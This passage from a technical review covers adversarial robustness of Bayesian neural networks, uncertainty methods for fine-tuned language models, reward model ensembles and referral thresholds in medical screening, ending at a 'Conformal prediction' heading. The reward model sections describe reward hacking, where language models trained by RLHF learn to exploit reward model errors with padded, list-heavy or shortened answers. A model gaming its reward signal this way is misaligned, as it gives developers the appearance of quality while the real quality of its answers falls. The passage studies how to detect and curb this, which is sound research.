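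After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues measured 2.2% accuracy for HMC on altered images of digits. They had also raised the limit on alterations from 0.1 to 0.3, so the errors don't account for the whole drop from 97%. A 2021 paper by Matthew Wicker and colleagues had the same errors and allows a cleaner comparison, because Feng and colleagues kept its limit. It reported 40% accuracy for HMC on altered images of clothing, which Feng and colleagues corrected to about 6%.

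### Results with stronger tests

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks and attacked the prediction averaged over ten sampled networks at each step. One of their methods, function-space variational inference, fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The table gives accuracy for a small convolutional network, with alterations limited to 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for clothing.

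| Method | Digits, ordinary | Digits, altered | Clothing, ordinary | Clothing, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| MC dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Mean-field | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

No method did better than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to about 3% of the brightness range, a ResNet-18 had 4.2% accuracy with MC dropout and 4.7% without it.

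It is less clear whether exact inference helps against smaller changes. Bortolussi and colleagues report that, when changes to digit images were limited to 0.1, the attack failed on 86% of images with HMC, 51% with mean-field inference and 33% with an ordinary network. HMC also did better against an attack that only queries the model. But their gradient attacks still averaged gradients, and Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller limits.

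To test how well uncertainty detects altered images, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary and altered images and discarded those with the most uncertain predictions first. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over discard rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5, a random one 50 and the worst possible one 12.5.

| Method | Digits, attack on the answer only | Digits, attack on answer and uncertainty | Clothing, attack on answer and uncertainty |
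|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 |
| MC dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| Mean-field | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 |

Except with HMC on digits, the models were more certain about the altered images than about the ordinary ones, so discarding uncertain inputs tended to remove ordinary images. For most methods, an attack aimed only at changing the model's answer was enough to cause this. HMC's detection score on digits stayed above chance, so Feng and colleagues' claim that detection failed for all the methods is too strong. Their HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and a larger one might behave differently.

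### Newer evidence and the effect of settings

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that MC dropout's uncertainty rises sharply when standard attacks alter face photographs, and recommends using this uncertainty as a warning signal. These attacks target the classifier's answer, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who also tries to keep uncertainty low. Some attacks lower uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that three strong attacks lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets.

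An attacker can also target a model's uncertainty directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) tests this on a small Bayesian neural network trained on digits. Letters should give this network high predictive entropy, but small changes to them nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits. Raising the entropy of ordinary digits was even easier, and an attacker could do this to make a system reject good inputs.

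Arce and colleagues sampled the posterior of a tiny network that predicts wine quality, using a self-tuning form of HMC, but this did not prevent attacks that alter the inputs. A modest change to the input measurements raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9. Attacks on the predicted value worked nearly as well when the attacker had the training data but not the network's design. That is a bad sign for ensembles, whose members usually share both the design and the training data.

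Some evidence suggests that combining networks helps. Gal and Smith found that an ensemble of dropout networks had fewer regions where it was wrongly confident, and resisted attack better, than a single dropout network. But Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which attacks defeated deep ensembles' ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. In their own tests, Feng and colleagues varied the prior, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. These settings mattered when changes to the input were small, but hardly at all when the changes were as large as the tests allowed. They kept the dropout rate at 0.1, so the tests don't show whether a higher rate would help.

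Adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data, has the best record of any defence. In the face-photograph study, it restored accuracy under attack to between 72% and 76%, while undefended networks failed completely. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) combines adversarial training with Bayesian networks, and its tests include attacks on entropy.

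### What to require of a robustness claim

An evaluator should ask for the following before accepting that an approximate posterior resists attack.

1. A stated limit on the changes, a statement of what the attacker knows, and an ordinary network of the same design tested in the same way.

2. An attack on the averaged prediction, with enough sampled networks that using more doesn't lower accuracy further. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence that randomly shifts its inputs. Averaging over ten shifts usually lowered the defence's AUROC by 5 to 10 points compared with a standard attack.

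3. Evidence that the attack works. Gradients should not vanish, the attack should do more harm than random noise, and accuracy should collapse once the limit is large enough. If it doesn't, Feng and colleagues advise fixing a few sampled networks and attacking those. A fixed set that breaks easily suggests that randomness was obstructing the test.

4. Several kinds of attack, including one that needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks with automatic convergence checks. A fixed suite still needs an attack designed for the particular defence beside it.

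5. Attacks on uncertainty in both directions if the system uses uncertainty to accept or reject inputs.

6. The same number of passes as in actual use, and repeated attempts if the system draws new networks for each query. If an altered input succeeds 20% of the time, ten independent attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 89%.

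## Applying the methods to language models and reward models

Training five small image classifiers is easy, but almost no one can afford to pretrain five language models. Storing them is also awkward, since five models with 8 billion weights each take up 80 GB at two bytes per weight. Most researchers therefore start from one pretrained model and represent uncertainty only about a small part that they add or retrain. The ensemble members then all share the pretrained model's mistakes. This matters most for reward models, because training a language model against one tends to find outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

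### Substitutes for a full ensemble

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains only a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W is a d_out × d_in matrix, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in. The rank r is small, and α is a fixed scale. Together, B and A form an adapter. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. After training, a user can add the correction to W, so predictions take no longer than before.

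Researchers use this and other small additions to replace a full ensemble in several ways:

- **Several adapters.** They train K adapters from different random starts on the same frozen model and average the predictions.
- **A distribution over one adapter.** They fit an approximate posterior to A and B, for example by the Laplace approximation, and draw adapters from it.
- **A Bayesian last layer.** They give only the output layer a distribution.
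- **Separate heads.** They train K small networks that all read the same features from the frozen model.

The last two need only one pass through the large model, but they can't represent uncertainty about its features. Adapters represent this uncertainty because each one changes the features a little.

Sampling several answers from one language model differs from sampling weights from an approximate posterior, because only the choice of words varies and the weights stay the same. If those weights give a wrong answer a probability of 95%, about 19 of 20 sampled answers will repeat it. Agreement between samples can still be a well-calibrated confidence score, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for pretrained models, but it contains no information about what other plausible weights would predict.

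A small calculation shows what a shared pretrained model does to an ensemble. Suppose the output of member k is the true value plus a common error b plus the member's own error, which is independent of the others and has variance s². The expected squared error of the average is then

b² + s²/K

With b = 2 and s = 1, the expected squared error is 5 for one member and 4.2 for an ensemble of five, and it stays above 4 however many members are added. The disagreement between members estimates only s, so it would be the same if b were 0 or 100.

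### A distribution over one adapter

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan et al., 2026) learns the distribution during fine-tuning. For each of the matrices A and B, it introduces a small random matrix U, 9 × 9 in the main tests. It multiplies U on both sides by learned matrices to expand it to the size of A or B, then adds a little Gaussian noise. U has a Gaussian distribution reshaped by a normalizing flow, and training maximizes the ELBO. Each draw of the two U matrices produces a different adapter. If the distribution shrinks to a point and the noise to zero, the result is an ordinary LoRA update. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million and takes about 1.23 times as long to train.

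The paper reports an ECE up to 84% lower than with ordinary LoRA. The largest reduction was on WinoGrande-S, a small set of two-choice questions, where the ECE of Llama 2 7B fell from 30.8% to 4.9%. The next table lists this result with averages over all six question-answering tasks and over four subjects (computer science, engineering, law and health) far from the elementary science questions used for fine-tuning. Prediction time is relative to ordinary LoRA.

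| Method | ECE, WinoGrande-S | ECE, average of six tasks | ECE, average of four distant subjects | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 30.8% | 18.0% | 35.5% | 1 |
| MC dropout | 29.5% | 17.3% | 35.0% | 4 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 25.2% | 15.2% | 30.7% | 3 |
| Fitted temperature | 12.8% | 6.4% | 18.2% | 1 |
| Laplace, last layer | 11.6% | 5.4% | 34.3% | 1.9 |
| Laplace, whole adapter | 7.8% | 4.8% | 17.2% | 4.4 |
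| BLoB (mean-field) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 19.2% | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 2.8 |

(The time for BLoB is for four samples, while its ECE is for ten.)

On familiar tasks, Bayesian-LoRA is no better calibrated on average than the Laplace approximation, which researchers had applied to adapters in 2024. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE on two of the six tasks. Fitting a temperature also removes most of the calibration error. The case for Bayesian-LoRA is stronger in prediction time and on the distant subjects, although an average ECE of 15.2% is still far too high for the model's confidence to be reliable.

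Two of the older methods, the checkpoint ensemble and last-layer Laplace, did badly, as one would expect from earlier sections. The checkpoint ensemble averages copies of the model saved during a single training run, which tend to make similar predictions. Last-layer Laplace was well calibrated on familiar questions but barely better than ordinary LoRA on distant ones, where uncertainty about the features probably matters more.

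On WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA had a low ECE, but its NLL of 0.79 was worse than the 0.68 from a fitted temperature and the 0.69 that a model would score by always giving each of the two answers 50%. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which lowers confidence by itself, so the distribution over weights may not account for all of the improvement in ECE.

The gains were smaller on larger models. Calibration was measured over the models' written reasoning on competition mathematics problems. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the ECE was 12.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.1% with Laplace and 5.8% with Bayesian-LoRA. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, the ECE was 9.0%, 7.1% and 6.3%. At this largest size, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE by about 29% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy did not fall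 in either case.

### Keeping the uncertainty of an early checkpoint

The October 2026 method of Xie and colleagues keeps a network's predictions close to those of a well-calibrated early checkpoint, and doesn't need a distribution over the weights. They used it to fine-tune Llama 3 8B with LoRA on multiple-choice science questions, and also tested the model on question sets it had not trained on.

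| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | ECE, ordinary | ECE, early checkpoint as anchor | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, early checkpoint as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 17.2% | 3.6% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| SciQ | SciQ | 6.4% | 2.2% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| ARC-Easy | SciQ | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
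| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

The choice of an early checkpoint matters, because the ECE on ARC-Challenge was 9.7% with a later, more accurate checkpoint as the anchor. A competing method, which trains the model to output an amount of evidence for each answer, came close to the early-checkpoint method on that dataset, with an ECE of 4.0%. The near tie depended on the binning. When the bins held equal numbers of predictions, the competing method's error was 10.0%, compared with 4.2% for the early-checkpoint method.

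These results are hard to compare with those for Bayesian-LoRA, which used a different base model. Xie and colleagues compared their method with ten other training methods, but not with a fitted temperature, a Laplace approximation or any Bayesian adapter. Choosing the early checkpoint requires validation labels, which can also be used to fit a temperature in seconds. Still, the method produces one adapter that predicts in a single pass, so it is attractive when prediction time is the main constraint.

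### Reward models

A reward model is a language model with a single numerical output, a score for an answer to a prompt. It usually learns from people's choices between two answers. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Scores of 2 and 1 thus give the first answer a 73% chance.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce answers with high scores. They normally subtract a KL divergence penalty from the score to keep the model close to the original. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

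Both methods favour answers with high scores, even when the answers don't deserve them. Past some point, further optimization raises the reward model's score but lowers the answers' true quality, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. This resembles the attacks in the previous section, except that nobody intends harm and the answers can change completely.

A single reward model's scores also depend partly on chance. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman.

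### Subtracting the disagreement

With an ensemble of reward models, developers can lower the score of any answer on which the members disagree:

score = mean − β · standard deviation

The table applies this and two related rules to three answers, each scored by three members. The standard deviations divide by K − 1.

| Rule | Answer 1: 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | Answer 2: 3.5, 3.4, 0.6 | Answer 3: 3.6, 3.5, 3.7 |
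|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.60 |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 1.90 | 0.85 | 3.50 |
| Mean − half the variance | 2.00 | 1.15 | 3.60 |
| Lowest member | 1.90 | 0.60 | 3.50 |

Answer 2 has a higher mean than answer 1, but one member gives it a very low score. The penalty puts answer 1 ahead at β = 1 and at any other β above about 0.32.

Now suppose that answer 3 is long, padded and nearly useless, and that all three members give higher scores to longer answers. Its scores are high and close together, so it wins under every rule. The penalty can catch a mistake only if some member does not make it, and a larger β doesn't help here because answers 1 and 3 have exactly the same standard deviation.

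Disagreement between ensemble members can also overstate uncertainty, because Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between scores. One member may score two answers 1 and 3 while another scores them 11 and 13. Their preferences are identical, but the standard deviation of their scores is large. Each member's scores can be kept centred on zero by adding a small penalty on (r₁ + r₂)² during training, where r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the two answers.

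### The first tests for and against

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models. The team used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, with 44 million parameters each in the main tests. The five members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

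With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the large judge's final score by about 30% over a single small reward model. The gain was about 75% when a quarter of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between people. Taking the lowest member's score or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented overoptimization in both cases, but plain averaging did not prevent it with the flipped labels.

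In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With the noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when the language model trained on their mean. It grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty, which kept the language model away from answers on which the members disagreed.

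Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, and they also overrated each other's top-scoring answers.

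The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. With best-of-n sampling, the chosen summary beat one from the original language model on 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs. The combining rule made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

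Even ensemble members from different runs shared some mistakes. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human preference data but roughly half of the ensemble-trained assistant's answers. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong way once answers move far from the training data.

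The two studies disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of error. Small reward models and randomly flipped labels produce errors that vary between ensemble members, and an ensemble removes these well. Human preference data also contain weak patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which every member learns and the language model then amplifies. The human data are closer to practice, so the second study is a better guide to the errors an ensemble will miss.

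The choice of judge can also hide reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues saw less of it when the judge was a larger T5 trained on the same preference data than when it was a separate language model not trained on those data. Developers should therefore evaluate the result with people or with a model of different origin. Reward models fine-tuned from several published language models might provide some of the diversity of separate pretraining runs, but neither study tested that.

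### Cheaper ensembles of reward models

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared a reward model with three linear heads to an ensemble of three full reward models. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and the judge had 6.7 billion. Both versions reached similar true scores in reinforcement learning, but the model with three heads needed one pass through the training data instead of three. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a study in which ensembles of LoRA adapters worked better against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

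*RewardUQ* (2026), released in February, made a much broader comparison of four methods:

1. Twenty small neural-network heads on a frozen language model.
2. Eight LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head.
3. MC dropout with 20 random masks just before the output layer. The reward here comes from how much fine-tuning raised the probability of an answer.
4. A single linear head with a Gaussian posterior from a Laplace approximation.

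The fourth method calculates an answer's uncertainty as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the list of features that the language model computes for the answer, and H grows as the training data cover more directions in the space of features. An answer gets a high uncertainty when its features point in a direction that is rare in the training data.

Each method gives an interval around the score. The study counts a comparison between two answers as confident if their intervals don't overlap. Its main score rewards confident right choices and penalizes confident wrong ones:

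score = C_right / (right + 0.2 · wrong) − C_wrong / (wrong + 0.2 · right)

Suppose a model makes 800 right choices and 200 wrong ones, and is confident in 400 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Its score is 400/840 − 40/360 = 0.37.

The base models were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with 0.6 to 8 billion that their developers had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The team ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods took more computation. The team trained on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

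No method was best throughout. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the 20 small heads beat it when the training data were UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three sets. The base model and its size mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it was already a reward model. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which could adapt the features. The gains from increasing model size diminished, which the study attributes to greater over-confidence.

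Calibration differed less between methods. The ECE of the predicted preferences was usually below 0.10, and the limits of the intervals were usually off by less than 0.04. With the 20 small heads, however, the error in the limits rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter model.

These findings support starting from an existing reward model and trying the Bayesian linear head first, because it is small. But *RewardUQ* deliberately left out reinforcement learning. It scored fixed answers, whereas a language model in training produces new ones as it is optimized for a higher score. A strong shared starting point could even make matters worse in that setting, because every head inherits the same learned preferences. The study doesn't show whether its ranking of the methods would hold during reinforcement learning.

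### What the penalty assumes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the common rules from one formula in June. They imagine an adversary who may replace the ensemble's distribution of scores with a worse one but pays a price, τ times the KL divergence, for changing it. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

score = −τ · log [ (1/K) Σₖ e^(−rₖ/τ) ]

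If τ is very large, changes are penalized so heavily that the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, it gives the lowest member's score. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, it gives exactly the mean minus 1/(2τ) times the variance. Developers then don't have to set the weight on the variance separately if they use the same τ here as for the KL penalty on the language model. The paper uses the same τ for simplicity, but acknowledges that the two penalties serve different purposes.

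The Gaussian assumption can fail badly in a small ensemble. Answer 2 in the table above had scores of 3.5, 3.4 and 0.6. At τ = 0.25, the full formula gives 0.87, while the Gaussian version gives −2.92, far below any member's score. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71% for five members with Gaussian scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as a default, because small ensembles estimate the finer shape of the distribution even less well. Their paper is a derivation without training experiments, and they stress that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the real uncertainty. A developer who tunes the weight by hand may simply be compensating for a variance that is too small or too large.

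Banerjee and colleagues use the variance differently. Instead of lowering the score, they make it more expensive for the language model to change the probability of an answer whose score is uncertain. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

e^( r / (c · variance) )

where c is a constant. With c = 1, a score of 2 gives a factor of 7.4 if the variance is 1, but only 1.6 if it is 4. For a score of −2 the factors are 0.14 and 0.61, so uncertainty also protects answers that look bad. The rule therefore depends on where zero lies on the scale of scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves open.

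In a simulated choice between three answers, the new policy had a 39% chance of being worse than the starting policy when the variance was ignored, and a 0.15% chance when it was used. The simulation drew each error independently from a Gaussian with mean zero, as the theory assumes. A reward model that overrates every long answer violates both assumptions, since its errors on those answers have a positive mean and are correlated.

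### A conformal alternative

Disagreement measures how much models differ from each other, but a developer needs to know how far their scores are from the correct ones. Conformal prediction measures this error directly, using held-out examples with known answers. It finds how wide the prediction intervals must be to cover, say, 90% of those examples, and uses that width for new cases.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also from June, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on numerical ratings to predict several quantiles of the rating. The quantiles divide the possible ratings into intervals of equal probability. For each held-out example, they found the narrowest block of one interval, then of two neighbouring intervals, and so on, and recorded how many intervals the block contained when it first covered the true rating. With 999 held-out examples and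 a coverage target of 90%, the 900th smallest count sets the number of intervals used for new answers. The prediction interval for a new answer is the narrowest block of that many neighbouring intervals, so it is wide when the answer's quantiles are widely spaced.

During reinforcement learning, the width would reduce an answer's influence. A common algorithm called GRPO compares the scores within a group of answers to the same prompt. In one example, a padded answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8, while the average of the group is 9. GRPO would then reinforce the padded answer and discourage the good one. Pan and colleagues multiply each answer's adjustment by

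signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance of this answer)

where the noise variance comes from the width of the interval. If the padded answer has a very wide interval, its weight falls to nearly zero.

To compare the method with deep ensembles and MC dropout, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in the datasets' ratings each method explained.

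| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty | MC dropout | Deep ensemble | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.607 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

The advantage is large, but better predictions could account for part of it, because each method both predicted its own scores and chose its own half of the answers.

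Held-out ratings give this method an advantage over ensemble disagreement because they expose errors that all members of an ensemble would share. If the model overrates padded answers and the held-out set contains enough of them, the intervals widen. However, the guarantee requires new answers to come from the same source as the held-out ones, and reinforcement learning changes that source by design. The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments cover only fixed datasets, and Pan and colleagues leave wider tests during training to future work. They also propose recalibrating as the language model changes, which would require new ratings of its current answers.

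## Turning an uncertainty estimate into a safety decision

The reward penalties in the previous section lower an answer's score when its quality is uncertain. A screening programme more often has to choose between letting the model decide a case and handing it to a person. The approximate posterior affects that choice when it moves the estimated chance of error across a threshold.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a referral

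Suppose an error costs 50 and a referral costs 1, in any unit. If the chance of error is p, an automatic decision has an expected cost of 50p, while a referral costs 1 whatever p is. The system should therefore refer when

50p > 1, or p > 0.02

The threshold of 0.02 assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs with probability e, the expected loss from a referral is 1 + 50e, and the threshold rises to 0.02 + e. With a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, only cases where the model's chance of error is above 7% are worth referring.

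Calibration matters most near the threshold for sending a case to a person. Suppose an error carries a loss of 50 and human review a loss of 1, which puts the threshold at a 2% chance of error. If the model estimates a 1% chance when the true chance is 4%, no one reviews the case, and the expected loss is 2 instead of 1. If it estimates 30% when the true chance is 40%, the mistake does no harm, because a person reviews the case either way. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only the gap between estimated and actual error rates, so it counts the harmless mistake as larger.

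When different errors carry different penalties, the system should choose the action with the lowest expected penalty over all possible labels. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that this rule is guaranteed to be optimal only with the exact model average. One response is to take the penalties into account when fitting the approximate posterior. *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) did this for a network that labels street scenes, and accuracy rose on cars and pedestrians without falling on the background. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) found that unequal penalties for misses and false alarms can greatly change what an approximation needs to capture. The drawback is that the fit suits one set of penalties, so a hospital that revised its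 penalties would have to fit the model again.

### One member that disagrees

Suppose the five members of an ensemble estimate the chance of harm as 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.2, and the loss from harm is 50. The decision depends on how the system combines these five estimates into one.

| Method | Chance of harm | Expected cost without referral | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical member | 0.001 | 0.05 | Automatic |
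| Dropout passes that stay close to that member | about 0.001 | about 0.05 | Automatic |
| Average of the logits | 0.0035 | 0.17 | Automatic |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.041 | 2.05 | Refer |
| Average of the probabilities, then T = 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.74 | Automatic |
| Highest member | 0.2 | 10 | Refer |

The temperature row is worrying because the best temperature for an ensemble is often below 1. Any T below about 0.81 would cancel this referral, even if it improved the NLL on ordinary held-out data.

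The fifth member may be wrong, but at these costs a referral is worthwhile if its estimate has more than about a 9% chance of being right.

The ensemble also has to contain such a member. If one in five of the networks that training could produce would give an estimate near 0.2, and the members are independent draws, then an ensemble of K members contains no such network with probability 0.8^K.

| Members | No member gives the high estimate | The average stays below 0.02 |
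|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% |
| 20 | 1% | 7% |

The columns differ for 20 members because one high estimate among 20 gives an average of only 0.011, so a referral requires two high estimates. Referring whenever any member exceeds the threshold would reduce the 7% to 1% but cause more false alarms. If each member independently gives a stray high estimate on 1% of safe cases, this rule refers 5% of safe cases with five members and 18% with 20.

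### Why rare, severe outcomes are the hardest

The fifth member raised the average from about 0.001 to 0.041, more than thirtyfold. If the other four members had predicted 0.5, a fifth prediction higher by the same amount would have raised the average from 0.50 to 0.54, and the case would have gone to a person anyway. Small probabilities therefore depend most on which networks the approximate posterior includes. More severe outcomes lower the threshold into this range. If the loss from harm is 50,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.002%.

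Estimates of a very low chance of harm are the hardest to check against data. If n independent cases pass without harm, the 95% upper limit on the chance of harm is roughly 3/n. Showing that the chance is below 2% therefore takes about 150 harmless cases, and showing that it is below 0.002% takes about 150,000. All of these cases have to resemble the ones the system will handle in use.

This problem barely changes the usual scores. Suppose one case in 1,000 has a true chance of harm of 0.041 and the model predicts 0.001. The error adds about 0.0001 nats to the average NLL and at most 0.00004 to the ECE. So two approximate posteriors could score almost the same on a large test set and still lead to opposite decisions on the cases that matter most.

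### Referral in retinal screening

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested referral with photographs of the retina. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 images from the United States to recognize the sight-threatening stages of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes. They then tested the networks on other American images and on 2,929 images from India, taken with different equipment from a different group of patients.

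Each test removed the cases the model was most uncertain about, as if a doctor had taken them over, and scored the model on the rest. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling eyes with sight-threatening disease from eyes without it.

| Method | US, none referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
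| MC dropout | 91.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 90.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field | 83.3 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |

On American images, referral helped every method, and MC dropout did best. On Indian images, referral made the single network, MC dropout and the ensemble much worse. Only mean-field inference, the weakest of the four on the familiar American images, kept its score. Without referral, all four methods had a higher AUROC on the Indian images than on the American ones, so a clinic that checked only that measure would have concluded that the models transferred well.

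Dropout's uncertainty estimates did slightly better than random referral on the Indian images, though Band and colleagues describe the failing estimates as no better than random. After 70% of the cases had gone to a doctor, dropout's accuracy on the rest was 88.2%, up from 86.8% on the full set. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of its most confident answers, compared with 2% on American images. Using the values above, the expected loss is about 6 for each of those automatic decisions and 1 for a referral. The best of the 12 methods in the study, an ensemble of mean-field networks, was still wrong on 6%.

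Another shift gave a different ranking. Referral worked when the team trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Dropout reached 100% accuracy on the remaining cases after referring about half of them. The single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more, and the other variational methods did worse than the single network. A referral system therefore needs testing on the kind of shift that is likely to occur in use.

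### Failure detection and treatment effects

In medical segmentation, the system has to decide whether to trust a whole outline of an organ. Kirscher and colleagues scored each scan by how little the ensemble members' outlines overlapped, then checked whether the scans with the most disagreement had the worst outlines. Deep ensembles had a slight advantage over cross-validation ensembles, whose members train on different parts of the data, but it did not carry over reliably to scans from new sites or with unusual disease. On retinal photographs from a hospital left out of training, the deep ensemble's area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.043 worse, although the uncertainty interval included zero. One of the other shifted datasets had only four patients.

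*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (Doyle, 2025) compared dropout with ensembles for predicting how much a treatment would help a particular person. A shared part of the network processes the person's features, then two separate outputs predict the outcome with and without treatment. The predicted effect is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the comparison used synthetic data with known effects. The table gives the rank correlation between the spread of each method's predictions and their error.

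| Shift | MC dropout, 1,000 passes | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Under strong shift, the ensemble's spread tracked error far better, but it was almost useless under weaker shift. Doyle attributes the weaker-shift result to the members converging on nearly the same solution. Sampling noise may also have contributed, since a spread estimated from five networks is much less precise than one from 1,000 passes. Testing a larger ensemble would help separate the two explanations. Until then, a low spread from five members is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

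Doyle also turned on dropout in one part of the network at a time. Under strong shift, the spread from the shared part alone correlated with error at 0.53, better than dropout's total spread. High spread from the shared part suggests a need for data on under-represented kinds of people, while high spread from the output parts suggests a need for more outcomes for the kinds already covered.

### Conformal prediction

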